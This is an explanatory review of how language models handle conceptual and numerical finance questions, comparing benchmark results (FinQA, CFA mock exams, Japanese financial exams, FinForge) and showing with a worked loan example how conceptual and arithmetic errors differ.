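# How well language models reason about finance: conceptual knowledge and numerical problem-solving across the branches of finance

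## What financial question-answering tests measure

In financial question answering, a computer system answers questions about money, markets and company accounts. Nearly all the systems tested today are large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text by predicting it one fragment at a time. Researchers test them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers. A model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Some benchmarks draw on professional exams, some on companies' annual reports, and some on questions from ordinary bank customers.

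A *conceptual question* is one that a person can answer by knowing or applying a financial idea or rule, without calculating a figure. An example is "Why does the price of a bond fall when interest rates rise?" A *calculation question* requires working out a figure, either as the answer or as a step towards it, such as the price of a particular bond after rates rise by one percentage point.

A low score on calculation questions doesn't necessarily mean that models are bad at arithmetic, because wrong answers to these questions can come from conceptual errors too. A *conceptual error* is a wrong answer caused by using the wrong method, formula, rule or assumption, on any type of question. An *arithmetic error* is a wrong answer caused by a slip in computing when the method was right. Matlin, Theerthala and colleagues (2026) report in *FinForge* that finance experts found both among models'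 wrong answers to calculation questions. A calculator fixes only arithmetic errors, so anyone who wants to improve a model or rely on it needs to know which kind of error it is making.

### One loan, several wrong answers

Take a loan of 200,000 over 25 years at 5% a year, with monthly compounding and equal monthly payments. Monthly compounding means that the lender charges a twelfth of 5%, about 0.417%, on the outstanding balance each month. Call that monthly rate r, the sum borrowed P, the number of payments n and the payment M. The payment has to be just large enough that all 300 payments, each discounted back to today at the monthly rate, add up to the sum borrowed:

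P = M/(1+r) + M/(1+r)² + … + M/(1+r)^n

Adding up the series and solving for M gives

M = P·r / (1 − (1+r)^−n)

Here P·r is 833.33 and (1+r)^−300 is 0.28725, so the payment is 833.33 / 0.71275, or about 1,169 a month.

A model can make a conceptual error on a calculation question even when its arithmetic is correct. Suppose it works out the payment for a loan repaid once a year and divides by 12. With r = 0.05 and n = 25, the same formula gives 14,190 a year, or 1,183 a month. This is too high because someone who pays monthly starts to reduce the balance after one month rather than twelve, so less interest builds up. Monthly compounding raises the cost a little, but by less than the earlier repayments lower it.

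On the same loan, a model making an arithmetic error might set up the right formula and get 0.28725 for the power, but then copy it into the next line as 0.27825. The payment would come out at 1,155.

A matching conceptual question would be whether a borrower pays less over the life of the loan with monthly payments than with yearly ones at the same quoted rate, and why. This requires no calculation, and a model could answer and explain it correctly but still divide by 12 when asked for the payment.

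| Working | Monthly payment | Distance from the right answer | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right formula, right sums | 1,169 | none | none |
| Yearly payment divided by 12 | 1,183 | +1.1% | conceptual |
| 5% taken as the rate after compounding | 1,156 | −1.1% | conceptual |
| 0.28725 copied as 0.27825 | 1,155 | −1.2% | arithmetic |
| Monthly rate rounded to 0.0042 | 1,174 | +0.4% | arithmetic |

The answers 1,155 and 1,156 are practically the same and have different causes. To tell them apart a grader has to read the working.

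Tang, E and colleagues (2025), in *FinanceReasoning*, sorted by cause 80 wrong answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, on problems where it could write code. Of the 40 failures on the hardest problems, 14 came from a wrong formula, 8 from misunderstanding the problem, 15 from faulty calculation and 3 from picking up the wrong number from the text or table. If wrong formulas and misunderstandings both count as conceptual errors, these made up 22 of 40 failures on hard problems and 8 of 20 on easy ones. The samples are small, and some failures had more than one cause. The line between conceptual and calculation errors is also a matter of judgement. The team counted mistakes over units, percentages and signs as calculation errors, but another grader might call some of them conceptual. Picking up the wrong number is a reading error that fits neither category, and any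 test built on documents will contain some.

### Why language models miscalculate

Software called a tokenizer cuts text into fragments, or tokens, before a language model processes it, so the model receives a number such as 200,000 as tokens rather than as a quantity. Tokenizers often cut numbers without regard for place value. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) gives the example of a tokenizer that keeps 12345 whole, because that string is common in the training data, but splits 12346 into 123 and 46. The tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-5 cuts digits into threes from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, where a person would group it as 1, 234 and 567.

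Language models predict an answer from left to right. *Exposing Numeracy Gaps* (2025) points out that arithmetic proceeds in the opposite direction. In written addition, a person starts with the units and carries leftwards, so the first digit of the result can depend on a carry from the units. A model that writes its answer without intermediate steps has to produce that first digit before it has written any of the digits to its right.

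*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, tested how well models from 2024 and 2025 add pairs of random numbers. Each model was given 100 pairs at every length from one digit to a hundred and asked for just the answer. Without code, every model's accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most already made errors at 20 digits. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Either the model shifted one number sideways before adding, or it got a borderline carry wrong, carrying when a column added up to 9 or failing to carry when it added up to 10. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which suggests that the tokenizer contributes to the errors. The carrying errors appeared to be independent, so if each borderline carry goes wrong with probability p,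 a sum with n of them comes out right with probability (1−p)^n.

Addition is probably not the main source of errors, since few sums in finance run to 20 digits. Loans, bonds and company valuations also need multiplication, division and powers. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models answering without lengthy reasoning did very poorly on those operations, though they handled addition and averages well. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a review, attributes the weakness to matching patterns instead of following a procedure, and cites work in which models got the first digit of a result right more easily than the last. This is a problem in finance because a wrong payment figure can look plausible if it starts with the right digits.

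Several techniques change this, and they act on different causes of error.

*Chain of thought* means prompting a model to write out its steps in words before the answer. For the loan, it would write the monthly rate, then the power, then the division. The model can build on each line, and a human grader can check it. But the model still predicts every figure, and a wrong one carries through to the final answer.

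*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduced *program of thought*, a method in which the model writes a short program and a computer runs it. For example, the model writes `P*r/(1-(1+r)**-n)` and the computer calculates the result. This removes most arithmetic errors, and a later section gives the measured gains. In the Google tests, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes did not run code, or ran it and then miscopied the result. The method also doesn't correct conceptual errors. If the program mistakenly divides the yearly payment by 12, the computer will do the division correctly and the answer will still be wrong.

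*Retrieval* finds relevant reference text or formulas and adds them to the prompt. It can supply the right page of an annual report, or the loan formula if the model lacks it, but it does not ensure that the model then applies the formula with the monthly rate and 300 payments.

*Reasoning models* are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. They can try a method, notice that the result looks odd and start again, so in principle they can catch conceptual errors as well as arithmetic ones. *Efficient numeracy* reports that a single calculation can take them 5,000 to 30,000 tokens. Ni ran Google's Gemini 3 on basic number tasks at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. The highest setting raised the share of exact answers from 63% to 85% on unusually long numbers, where the procedure is long. On numbers of ordinary length, which the model could already answer directly,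 it lowered the share from 92.5% to 86.4%, and the average request used 21 times as many tokens.

### Answer formats and what they hide

Multiple choice is the easiest format to grade, but lucky guesses raise the scores. Blind guessing scores 33% on average with three options and 25% with four. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score with m options is k + (1−k)/m. A score of 70% then corresponds to answering 55% of the questions without guessing when there are three options, and 60% when there are four. The true share may be lower, because a model can often rule out an option or two before guessing.

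The wrong options also affect whether a question exposes a mistake. If the choices for the loan are 1,169, 1,350 and 1,600, a model that has divided by 12 and got 1,183 will pick the nearest option, 1,169, and get full marks. If 1,183 is one of the choices, the model will pick it and fail. Good exam writers therefore base their wrong options on common mistakes.

Much of the testing draws on the exams for two professional qualifications. The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) programme, run by the CFA Institute, is for investment analysts and portfolio managers. Candidates take three exams in order. Levels I and II are multiple choice with three options, and the Level II questions are based on short case studies. Level III adds written answers. The Financial Risk Manager (FRM) certification, from the Global Association of Risk Professionals, covers measuring and managing risk in banks and funds.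 It has two multiple-choice exams with four options per question. The exact pass criteria for the CFA are not public (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, *FinanceBench*), so a claim that a model "passed" relies on an estimate of the pass mark.

Open questions with numerical answers nearly eliminate lucky guesses, but the test designer has to decide how much error to allow. With a tolerance of 1%, the answer of 1,183 in the loan example narrowly fails. At an interest rate of 3% instead of 5%, dividing the yearly payment by 12 gives 957 instead of the correct 948, an error of 0.9%, so the same conceptual mistake passes. Tang and colleagues allow only 0.2% and require the right sign, unit and number of decimals. That would catch the mistake at either rate, but it would also fail a model that chose the right method and rounded the monthly rate to 0.0042.

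A strict tolerance is useful only if the answer key is correct. The same team checked the questions in four public test sets and amended between 10% and 30% of each set because of wrong answers and ambiguous wording. These flaws accounted for much of the apparent weakness of the model DeepSeek-V3 on one set, which asks about company reports. The model's score rose from 62% to 85% after the corrections, even though the marking had become stricter.

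Essays and other free-text answers are closest to what a client or manager would read, but they are slow to grade. Islam and colleagues had people check 2,400 answers by hand. Many later studies use a *model judge*, a language model that grades the answers, and *AgenticRAG* (2026) combines one with manual review. That paper distinguishes questions about a specific line item or ratio, which have one unambiguous answer and are easy to verify, from questions such as what drove a change in margins. Grading the second kind requires some knowledge of finance. If the judge makes the same conceptual error as the model being tested, or mistakes fluent prose for sound reasoning, the wrong answer gets full marks and the score doesn't reveal the error.

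### The early benchmarks, and the trouble with one number

The first large tests covered arithmetic on figures from company reports. For *FinQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), eleven finance professionals wrote 8,281 questions about pages from the earnings reports of large American companies. They also wrote a small program for each question showing how to reach the answer, such as "subtract, then divide". Most questions needed only one or two steps. The best system at the time answered 61% correctly, compared with 91% for experts and 51% for non-experts hired online.

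Those programs allowed separate scores for the final figure and the method. According to the paper, a model sometimes reaches the right figure by chance. In one of its examples, the question was about the percentage change in the total value of a block of shares, but the model left out the value per share and computed the change in the number of shares. Because the value per share was 42 dollars in both years, the wrong method still gave the right answer, a fall of 6.4%.

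*TAT-QA* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2021) contains 16,552 questions about tables and the paragraphs around them. Answers must also have the right scale, because a table may print 105,226 and show only in its heading that the amounts are in millions. Only about 42% of the questions involve arithmetic. In more than half, the answer is text or a number copied from the page, so the overall score largely measures reading. FinQA and TAT-QA are now almost too easy to test strong models. On the corrected versions that Tang and colleagues used in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored 87% on questions from FinQA and 94% on questions from TAT-QA.

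FinanceBench (2023) uses whole filings, whereas earlier tests used single pages. It has 10,231 questions about 40 companies listed in the United States, and most studies use the 150 that are public. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) found that, of the 141 public questions still usable, 53 ask for a single figure from the document and 47 need a complex calculation. The documents average about 143 pages. Later sets also use long documents. *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026) lists one from 2024 that repeats the FinQA questions with the full report attached, about 123,000 words long.

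The best-known FinanceBench result is that GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model in late 2023, gave a wrong answer or none to 81% of the public questions when it had to retrieve passages from a store of all the filings. The same model got 79% right when its prompt contained nearly the whole report, a much less well-known result recounted in The Decoder's *Language models are a poor choice for answering financial questions study says*. Its financial knowledge and arithmetic were the same in both runs, so it did worse in the first because it failed to find the right page.

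*BizBench* (Koncel-Kedziorski, Krumdick and colleagues, 2023; final version 2024) was the first of these tests to measure the abilities separately. Its eight tasks cover financial knowledge, finding figures in documents, and calculation by writing code. GPT-4 averaged 84.6% across them. It completed all 50 financial formulas in one task correctly and scored 80.1% on multiple-choice conceptual questions, but 63.6% on calculation problems in the style of professional exams. The researchers then read its 44 wrong answers to those problems. They attributed 37 to gaps in business and financial knowledge, 4 to ambiguous questions, and 3 to slips over units or basic maths. None came from extracting the wrong number or from broken code. With the computer doing the arithmetic, the remaining errors were almost entirely conceptual. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the result shows that a model can know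 a formula without knowing when to use it.

Question format affects even this comparison, because the conceptual questions had three or four answer options and the exam calculation problems had none. Correcting for guessing with the formula above lowers the conceptual score from 80.1% to about 72% and narrows the gap between conceptual and calculation questions from 16 points to 8.

A single overall score hides these differences. GPT-4 scores 77% if its conceptual result counts four times as much as its numerical one, and 67% if the weights are reversed. Two models that both score 70% might be equally good at everything, or one might get 90% of conceptual questions right but only half of the calculations. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) therefore proposes separate scores for each concept and skill. Kensho's *Finance Fundamentals*,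 a public leaderboard of 600 questions that grew out of BizBench, still ranks models by their average over knowledge, extraction and quantitative reasoning, but also shows the three scores separately. For someone choosing a model to work out loan payments, the quantitative reasoning score is more useful than the overall rank.

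## Professional exams: conceptual and calculation questions compared

CFA exams mix conceptual and calculation questions, and most studies that use them report one score for both. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted the two types separately. They gave three OpenAI models 1,560 multiple-choice questions from the CFA Institute's mock exams: 900 from Level I, 440 from Level II and 220 from Level III. The models were GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024; o1, a reasoning model from the same year; and o3-mini, a smaller, cheaper reasoning model from early 2025. Newer models have since replaced all three.

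A GPT model sorted the questions. It tagged a question as calculation if the answer, or a step towards it, required an explicit computation. That gave 374 calculation questions and 1,186 conceptual ones. The models answered every question twice, once unaided and once with retrieval, which added five passages from the official CFA curriculum to the prompt. Dividing the right answers by the number of questions gives these scores:

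| Model | Conceptual, unaided | Calculation, unaided | Conceptual, with retrieval | Calculation, with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 44.7% | 82.3% | 41.7% |
| o1 | 90.6% | 92.5% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| o3-mini | 81.3% | 88.5% | 83.6% | 91.4% |

Unaided, GPT-4o scored 35 points higher on conceptual questions than on calculation questions. The two reasoning models did better on calculation questions, o1 by two points and o3-mini by seven. With only 374 calculation questions, o1's lead could be due to chance, but o3-mini's is too large for that. Yao and colleagues' own counts for these two models contradict their claim that models answer conceptual questions more reliably "across the board".

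The mix of exam levels doesn't explain the reversal, because it slightly lowered o3-mini's calculation score relative to its conceptual score. Calculation questions make up 39% of Level II but only 18% of Levels I and III, and o3-mini scored lower on Level II than on Level I. If it had done equally well on both types of question within each level, it would have scored about 82% on calculation questions and 83% on conceptual ones.

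### How much of GPT-4o's gap came from the prompt

A score of 44.7% is very low for questions with three options. By the formula in the previous section, it corresponds to answering 17% of the calculation questions without guessing. This is hard to reconcile with how well models of that period did on financial arithmetic elsewhere.

A likely reason is that the prompt required the letter of the answer first, followed by an explanation of up to 100 words. GPT-4o therefore had to choose a letter before writing any working. The order matters little for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they write their answer.

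In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o on official Level I mock exams from the same year. It scored 80.0% when asked for the letter alone, close to the 78.6% that Yao and colleagues found at that level, and 90.6% when asked to reason step by step first. With step-by-step reasoning, it also got all 43 questions on quantitative methods right, including about 17 that need a calculation. At Level II, where calculation questions are more common, writing out the steps raised the score only from 71.6% to 73.9%. The prompt probably explains a large part of GPT-4o's gap, but perhaps not all of it.

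### What caused the wrong answers

Yao and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers by cause, using the runs with retrieval. They took their four labels from a 2023 study of ChatGPT and GPT-4 by Callanan and colleagues:

- A *knowledge error* means that the model misunderstood a concept or used the wrong formula.
- A *reasoning error* means that it had the right knowledge but misread the question, drew a false conclusion along the way or made up a fact.
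- A *calculation error* means that it had the right formula but computed, compared or converted the figures wrongly.
- An *inconsistency error* means that its explanation was entirely right but it chose the wrong letter.

Adding up the three exam levels gives these totals:

| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Calculation | Inconsistency | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 165 | 101 | 51 | 111 | 428 |
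| o1 | 68 | 36 | 5 | 3 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 124 | 91 | 7 | 3 | 225 |
| Total | 357 | 228 | 63 | 117 | 765 |

With retrieval, GPT-4o got 218 calculation questions wrong, but only 51 of its 428 total errors were labeled as calculation errors, so at least 167 of the 218 wrong answers had some other cause. Yao and colleagues attribute nearly half of GPT-4o's unaided errors to miscalculation, but that figure counts all wrong answers to calculation questions, whatever the cause.

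The 111 inconsistency errors support the explanation based on the prompt. If a model has to pick a letter before working out the answer, its reasoning will sometimes lead to a different option. The two reasoning models together made only six such errors.

Knowledge errors account for 357 of the 765 errors, or about 47%. The paper's text gives 61.68%, which matches the table only if Level I is left out (264 of 428). At Level I, reasoning errors outnumbered knowledge errors 142 to 93. If both kinds count as conceptual, they make up 93% of o1's errors and 96% of o3-mini's.

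These shares are probably somewhat too high. The labels are based on explanations of at most 100 words, which leave little room to show calculations. A slip in the middle of a long calculation might not appear there, and a grader could then mistake the wrong result for a wrong method. But it would take many such slips to change the overall finding for the reasoning models, because o1 got only 25 calculation questions wrong and o3-mini only 32.

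Retrieval should help most when a model lacks knowledge, and the scores mostly fit that. Each model gained between two and three points on conceptual questions, or 25 to 33 more correct answers. On calculation questions, GPT-4o got 11 fewer right, o1 got 3 more and o3-mini got 11 more. Yao and colleagues conclude that retrieval leaves calculation accuracy virtually unchanged. That is accurate for o1, but o3-mini gained slightly more on calculation questions (2.9 points) than on conceptual ones (2.4).

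The largest gain was at Level III, where four-fifths of the questions are conceptual and o1's score rose from 79.1% to 87.7%. At Level I, o1's score did not change. All of these figures are net, so they can hide answers that changed in both directions. *FinExam-10K* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that, on a larger set of exam questions, retrieval corrected hundreds of wrong answers but also made many right ones wrong.

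### The reasoning models of 2025

Patel and colleagues used 980 questions from three Level I exams, two Level II exams and three Level III exams. The Level III exams included written answers as well as multiple choice. The Level I and II exams came from the CFA Institute, and the Level III exams came from AnalystPrep, a company that sells practice exams. The team tested six models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. All six passed all three levels, based on pass marks the team estimated.

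Gemini 3.0 Pro had the best Level I score, 97.6%, which the abstract mistakenly lists as a Level II score. GPT-5 led Level II with 94.3%. On Level III, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 86.4% of the multiple-choice questions right, and Gemini 3.0 Pro earned 92.0% of the marks for written answers. High scores on these exams are now common. In *FIRE* (2026), a benchmark that includes several professional certifications, 11 of 14 results on CFA questions were above 85%.

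Quantitative methods, which covers statistics and the time value of money, was a weak point for earlier models. The six models got one of 258 answers wrong in this subject at Level I and none of 72 at Level II. However, only about 40% of the Level I questions and half of the Level II questions in the subject need a calculation.

Patel and colleagues break errors down by subject, not question type, so their results can't directly confirm the reversal, but they do limit how large the gap between question types could be. About 119 of the 540 Level I questions need a calculation, none of them in ethics. When GPT-5 wrote out its reasoning, it made 18 errors at this level, 14 of them outside ethics. If all 14 were on calculation questions, it got 88% of those and 99% of the conceptual questions right. If none were, the scores were 100% and 96%. Either type could have been harder for GPT-5, but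 the gap can't have been as large as GPT-4o's.

Comparisons with older studies need caution because the exam has changed. Of the Level I questions that Callanan and colleagues used in 2023, 42.4% needed a calculation, compared with 22.0% in Patel and colleagues' set. In quantitative methods, the share fell from 70.5% to 39.5%. The CFA Institute moved basic calculations into preparatory reading in 2024 and put more weight on applying concepts. The two sets also come from different publishers, which may account for some of the difference.

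A change of this size in the question mix can turn a fail into a pass. In tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 79.5% of conceptual questions and 44.7% of calculation questions correctly. A model with those scores would get about 65% on the older mix and 72% on the newer one, and the Level I pass mark is usually estimated at 70%. The change would move the total for a model with o1's scores by less than half a point. A smaller share of calculation questions could therefore explain part of the apparent progress between 2023 and 2025, but far from all of it. When Patel and colleagues ran the old models on the new questions, ChatGPT still scored only 59% to 64% at Level I.

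### Ethics as the weak subject

About one question in seven on these exams concerns professional ethics. A typical ethics question describes what an analyst did and asks whether it broke the CFA Institute's standards of conduct. Almost none of the ethics questions require a calculation.

Patel and colleagues report that the strongest reasoning models, GPT-5, both Gemini models and Claude Opus 4.1, had error rates of about 17% to 21% on Level II ethics. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 each got 11 of the 24 questions wrong, or 46%. Pooled across all six models, the error rate at Level II was 28% in ethics and 7% in everything else, while at Level I it was 11% in ethics and under 4% in everything else. With only 24 ethics questions at Level II, one question moves a model's score by four points, so the ranking of individual models means little. The pooled difference is more reliable because it appears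 at both levels.

In one of its mistakes, GPT-5 identified the relevant rules but applied them too strictly. An analyst and a supervisor had built a model for choosing investments, for their own use. After they showed it to their employer's research director, who said the firm didn't need it, they sold it to a pension manager and told the employer about the sale. GPT-5 cited the standards on loyalty to an employer and on outside pay, and concluded that both people had broken them because they had no prior written consent. According to the answer key, neither had broken them, because they had offered the model to the firm first and disclosed the sale.

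If this kind of mistake is typical, adding the text of the rules to the prompt should not help much, and the results from Yao and colleagues suggest that it doesn't. With passages from the ethics curriculum in the prompt, o3-mini stayed at 58.3% on Level II ethics, and o1 fell from 88.3% to 85.0%. At Level III, o3-mini improved from 61.9% to 69.0%, but that is a difference of only three questions. Although o3-mini was trained to reason at length, without the passages it did worse than GPT-4o on ethics at these two levels, with 61 right answers out of 102 against 72.

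Yao and colleagues nevertheless suggest using advanced models for compliance monitoring, because these models scored above 93% on ethics. Those scores come only from Level I, and they don't fit the number of questions. The paper reports that o1 scored 98.28% on 135 ethics questions, but no whole number of correct answers gives that percentage. The Level II and III scores do fit their question counts, but they are much lower and are a poor basis for letting a model judge compliance unsupervised.

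Reasoning models do worse on conceptual questions than on calculation questions, and ethics alone does not explain the gap for o3-mini. Without the ethics questions from Levels II and III, its conceptual score rises from 81% to about 83%, still five points below its calculation score.

Disputed answer keys may explain some of the rest. A calculation usually has one defensible result, while a conceptual question can require choosing the "most accurate" of several nearly true statements. Another of GPT-5's recorded errors was on a question about Modigliani and Miller's first proposition, which holds that, without taxes, a company's value doesn't depend on how it splits its funding between debt and shares. GPT-5 chose the statement that any rise in the cost of equity exactly offsets the greater use of cheaper debt. The answer in the key was that shareholders demand a higher return as debt increases.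 GPT-5 had rejected that statement as belonging to the second proposition, which is where finance textbooks usually put it. A finance lecturer might well have marked GPT-5's answer correct. If several questions are like this, a model with perfect knowledge would still score below 100% on the conceptual part.

### Newer models and unseen questions

Yao and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and these may have seen some of the questions during training. Patel and colleagues raise the same possibility about their mock exams, which were fairly new and behind a paywall, because people may have paraphrased or discussed the questions online. Two benchmarks from 2026 help test whether the pattern holds for newer models, and one of them used questions that were almost certainly new to the models.

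*FINESSE-Bench* (Stanishevskii, Zmitrovich and colleagues, 2026) contains questions in the style of all three CFA levels, along with 544 questions on trading derivatives, which are contracts, such as options, whose value depends on the price of something else. The derivatives questions rely heavily on calculation and ask for a figure or a short answer, not a multiple-choice selection. GPT-5.2 graded all the answers.

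Five of the strongest models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-Plus, GLM-5 and GPT-5.2) scored 87–90% at Level I, 89–92% at Level II and 80–84% at Level III. Each did slightly better at Level II than at Level I, although Level II has longer cases and more multi-step calculation. Each scored 6 to 11 points lower at Level III than at Level II. Level III covers portfolio management, planning for wealthy clients and complicated ethics cases. We would expect this pattern if calculation were no longer the main difficulty.

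On the derivatives questions, the same five models scored between 78% and 87%. The Level I scores need a correction for guessing before the two can be compared. Assuming three options per question, as in the real exam, the correction lowers them to between 81% and 85%. After this correction, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 did better on derivatives than at Level I, Qwen3.5-Plus did about the same, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 did worse. So calculation is no longer a consistent weakness of the strongest models, and whether they do better or worse on it varies by model.

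Some small models still do worse on calculation questions than on conceptual ones. Fin-R1, a small model trained for finance, scored 70% at Level I and 29% on derivatives. Qwen3-8B scored 77% and 56%. Correcting for guessing narrows the gaps to 25 and 10 points. Anyone who runs a small model to save money or keep data in-house can expect it to be worse at calculation.

There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The questions came from public websites and study materials, so some are probably in the models' training data. The paper doesn't report separate scores for conceptual and calculation questions or for ethics. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5.4 scored 73% at Level I, 14 points below the older GPT-5.2. The lower score may reflect a problem with how the test was run rather than a gap in the model's knowledge.

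The evidence is also mixed. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *RealFin* that complex calculation was the hardest type of exam-style question for all five general-purpose models they tested.

The best evidence on unseen questions comes from Japan. Sugiura, Makino and Ishida (2026), in *JFinBench*, built a test of 321 questions from six Japanese financial exams published or held between May and August 2026. They ran 12 models, including Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For every model whose developer reports when its training data ends, the exams came later. Most of the developers don't report a date, so some contamination is still possible. The scores below are for models working without tools:

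| Exam | Type of answer | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Qwen3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public accountant, first stage | Multiple choice | 97.1% | 96.8% | 84.2% | 65.9% |
| Tax accountant | Essays and long forms | 79.4% | 73.7% | 48.1% | 28.8% |
| Financial planner | Multiple choice and short answers | 100% | 99.5% | 87.7% | 39.5% |
| Bank counter services | Multiple choice and short answers | 100% | 99.0% | 90.9% | 73.7% |
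| Nissho bookkeeping | Mostly computed figures | 100% | 96.9% | 96.8% | 87.4% |
| Zensho bookkeeping | Mostly computed figures | 98.0% | 96.0% | 92.9% | 79.8% |

The two bookkeeping exams are the closest thing here to a set of calculation questions, and the leading models get nearly all of them right. Because these exams have no answer options, the high scores also count against the possibility that multiple-choice options alone produced the reversal in the CFA results. On a multiple-choice calculation question, a model can detect a mistake and try again when its result matches none of the options, but it has no such check on a conceptual question.

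The pattern is clearest in the weaker models. All nine open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) scored higher on both bookkeeping exams than on the public accountant exam, which covers accounting, auditing and company law. Qwen3.8 Flash scored 14 points higher on one bookkeeping exam and more than 21 points higher on the other. Difficulty explains some of the gap, because the Zensho bookkeeping exam is mainly for high-school students. But the Nissho exam is an advanced test for adults, and most of the nine models scored even higher on it than on the Zensho exam.

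Sugiura and colleagues had GPT-5.1 sort the failed answers by cause. Missing or wrong knowledge was the most common cause overall, and errors of arithmetic alone were rare. In a typical failure, a model correctly described the purpose of a law but couldn't list its conditions. One of the researchers checked 30 of GPT-5.1's labels and agreed with 26. All four disagreements were over whether a failure was due to knowledge or reasoning, so the finding that arithmetic errors are rare is more reliable than the finding that knowledge was the most common cause.

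The tax accountant exam is the only one on which the models did not score highly. It combines essays on tax law with forms of up to about 40 linked blanks, so one wrong rule or figure can make several entries wrong. The overall score is not enough to tell whether a low-scoring model did not know the law, applied it to the wrong amounts or miscalculated. The researchers used a tutoring company's answers as the key because the official source publishes only the questions.

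In a second round, the models could search the web and run code. Every model improved, by between 0.6 points (Claude Fable 5) and 29.9 points (GLM 5.3 Flash). The four models whose tool use the team analysed searched the web on 56% to 66% of the questions and ran calculations on only 9% to 28%, so they were mostly looking up facts and rules. On one accounting question, Claude Fable 5 failed three times without tools because it relied on rules that an amendment had changed in March 2026. With access to the government's database of laws, it got the question right three times out of three. The original error was conceptual, but it came from out-of-date knowledge rather than poor understanding.

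### Closed questions and estimated pass marks

Professional exams are useful for comparing question types because experts write the questions, the syllabus is public and most answers are easy to mark. A high score is good evidence that a model knows the standard rules and formulas and can apply them to a case someone else has prepared.

Exam scores are weaker evidence that a model can find the right problem to solve. An exam case normally includes every fact the candidate needs, leaves out most of what they don't, and has a correct answer. The question usually makes clear which part of the syllabus applies. Clients and managers usually don't set out a problem this way. In the loan example from the previous section, an exam would state that interest compounds monthly, while a borrower might not know to mention it. High scores on calculation questions therefore show that a model can calculate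 once the problem is fully specified, but reveal little about whether it can decide which figures belong in the calculation.

Written answers are closer to real work but harder to mark. Patel and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini grade the Level III essays. When they told Gemini 3.0 Pro to reason step by step, its essay score rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while its multiple-choice score fell slightly. They note that model judges tend to favour longer answers, so some of the gain may be due to length. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), a study of 23 models on Level III, used both human graders and a model judge. The leading models passed under both, so lenient marking by the model judge is unlikely to explain the passes.

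Whether a model passes also depends on a pass mark that researchers have to estimate. For Levels I and II, Yao and colleagues and Patel and colleagues use thresholds that Callanan and colleagues took from online forum discussions. For Level III, Patel and colleagues require an average of 63% across multiple choice and essays, a figure from a website for exam candidates, while *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* requires 65%. In Patel and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o averaged 63.2% when it answered without writing out its reasoning, which would pass at 63% but not at 65%.

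Minimum scores for individual topics matter even more. Yao and colleagues also require at least 50% in every topic at Level III, but Patel and colleagues do not. Patel and colleagues' Level III set has 12 multiple-choice questions on measuring investment performance. GPT-5 got 3 of them right, Gemini 3.0 Pro got 4, and Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 got 5 each. If the 50% rule applied to that topic, these four of the six reasoning models that passed Level III would have failed it.

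## Question sets that span the branches of finance

To compare branches of finance, researchers need hundreds of questions on each one, and hiring experts to write them is slow and expensive. Several teams now use language models instead. This is cheap, but a model can give a wrong answer to its own question or write one with no definite answer, so the reliability of the scores depends on how well someone checked the questions.

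### How FinForge generates its questions

Matlin and colleagues, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, released FinForge in January 2026. They divided finance into eleven branches and picked websites for each one, leaving out discussion forums and informal opinion sites. Software then collected more than 100,000 documents from these sites. The team drew a sample of 10,000, in proportion to the size of each branch, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and cheap Google model from 2025, produced 10,000 questions from them in five stages:

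1. The model analyses a document for causes and effects, competing hypotheses, necessary assumptions and what might have happened otherwise.
2. It picks one idea to test, rates the difficulty from 1 (recall) to 5 (expert-level synthesis) and extracts the passages that the question will need.
3. It writes a multiple-choice question with a correct answer, plausible wrong options and a short explanation. All the necessary facts have to be in the question, because the models being tested won't see the document.
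4. It labels the question by topic, difficulty and the skill it tests.
5. A model judge checks that the question is relevant to finance, answerable without outside context, consistent, clear and hard enough. Failing any one of these checks means rejection.

Filtering removed half of the questions and left 5,000. The most common reasons for rejection were missing context, ambiguous options and a difficulty rating that didn't match the document. Three finance experts then reviewed 500 of the remaining questions, although the abstract describes all 5,000 as "human-validated".

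### Scores by branch

Qwen 3 235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has the highest overall score in the results table, 77.1%. It scored 87.4% in markets and derivatives, 73.9% in corporate finance and valuation, and 61.0% in personal finance and wealth management. GPT-4o scored 73.4% overall but had the best score in personal finance, 65.3%. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

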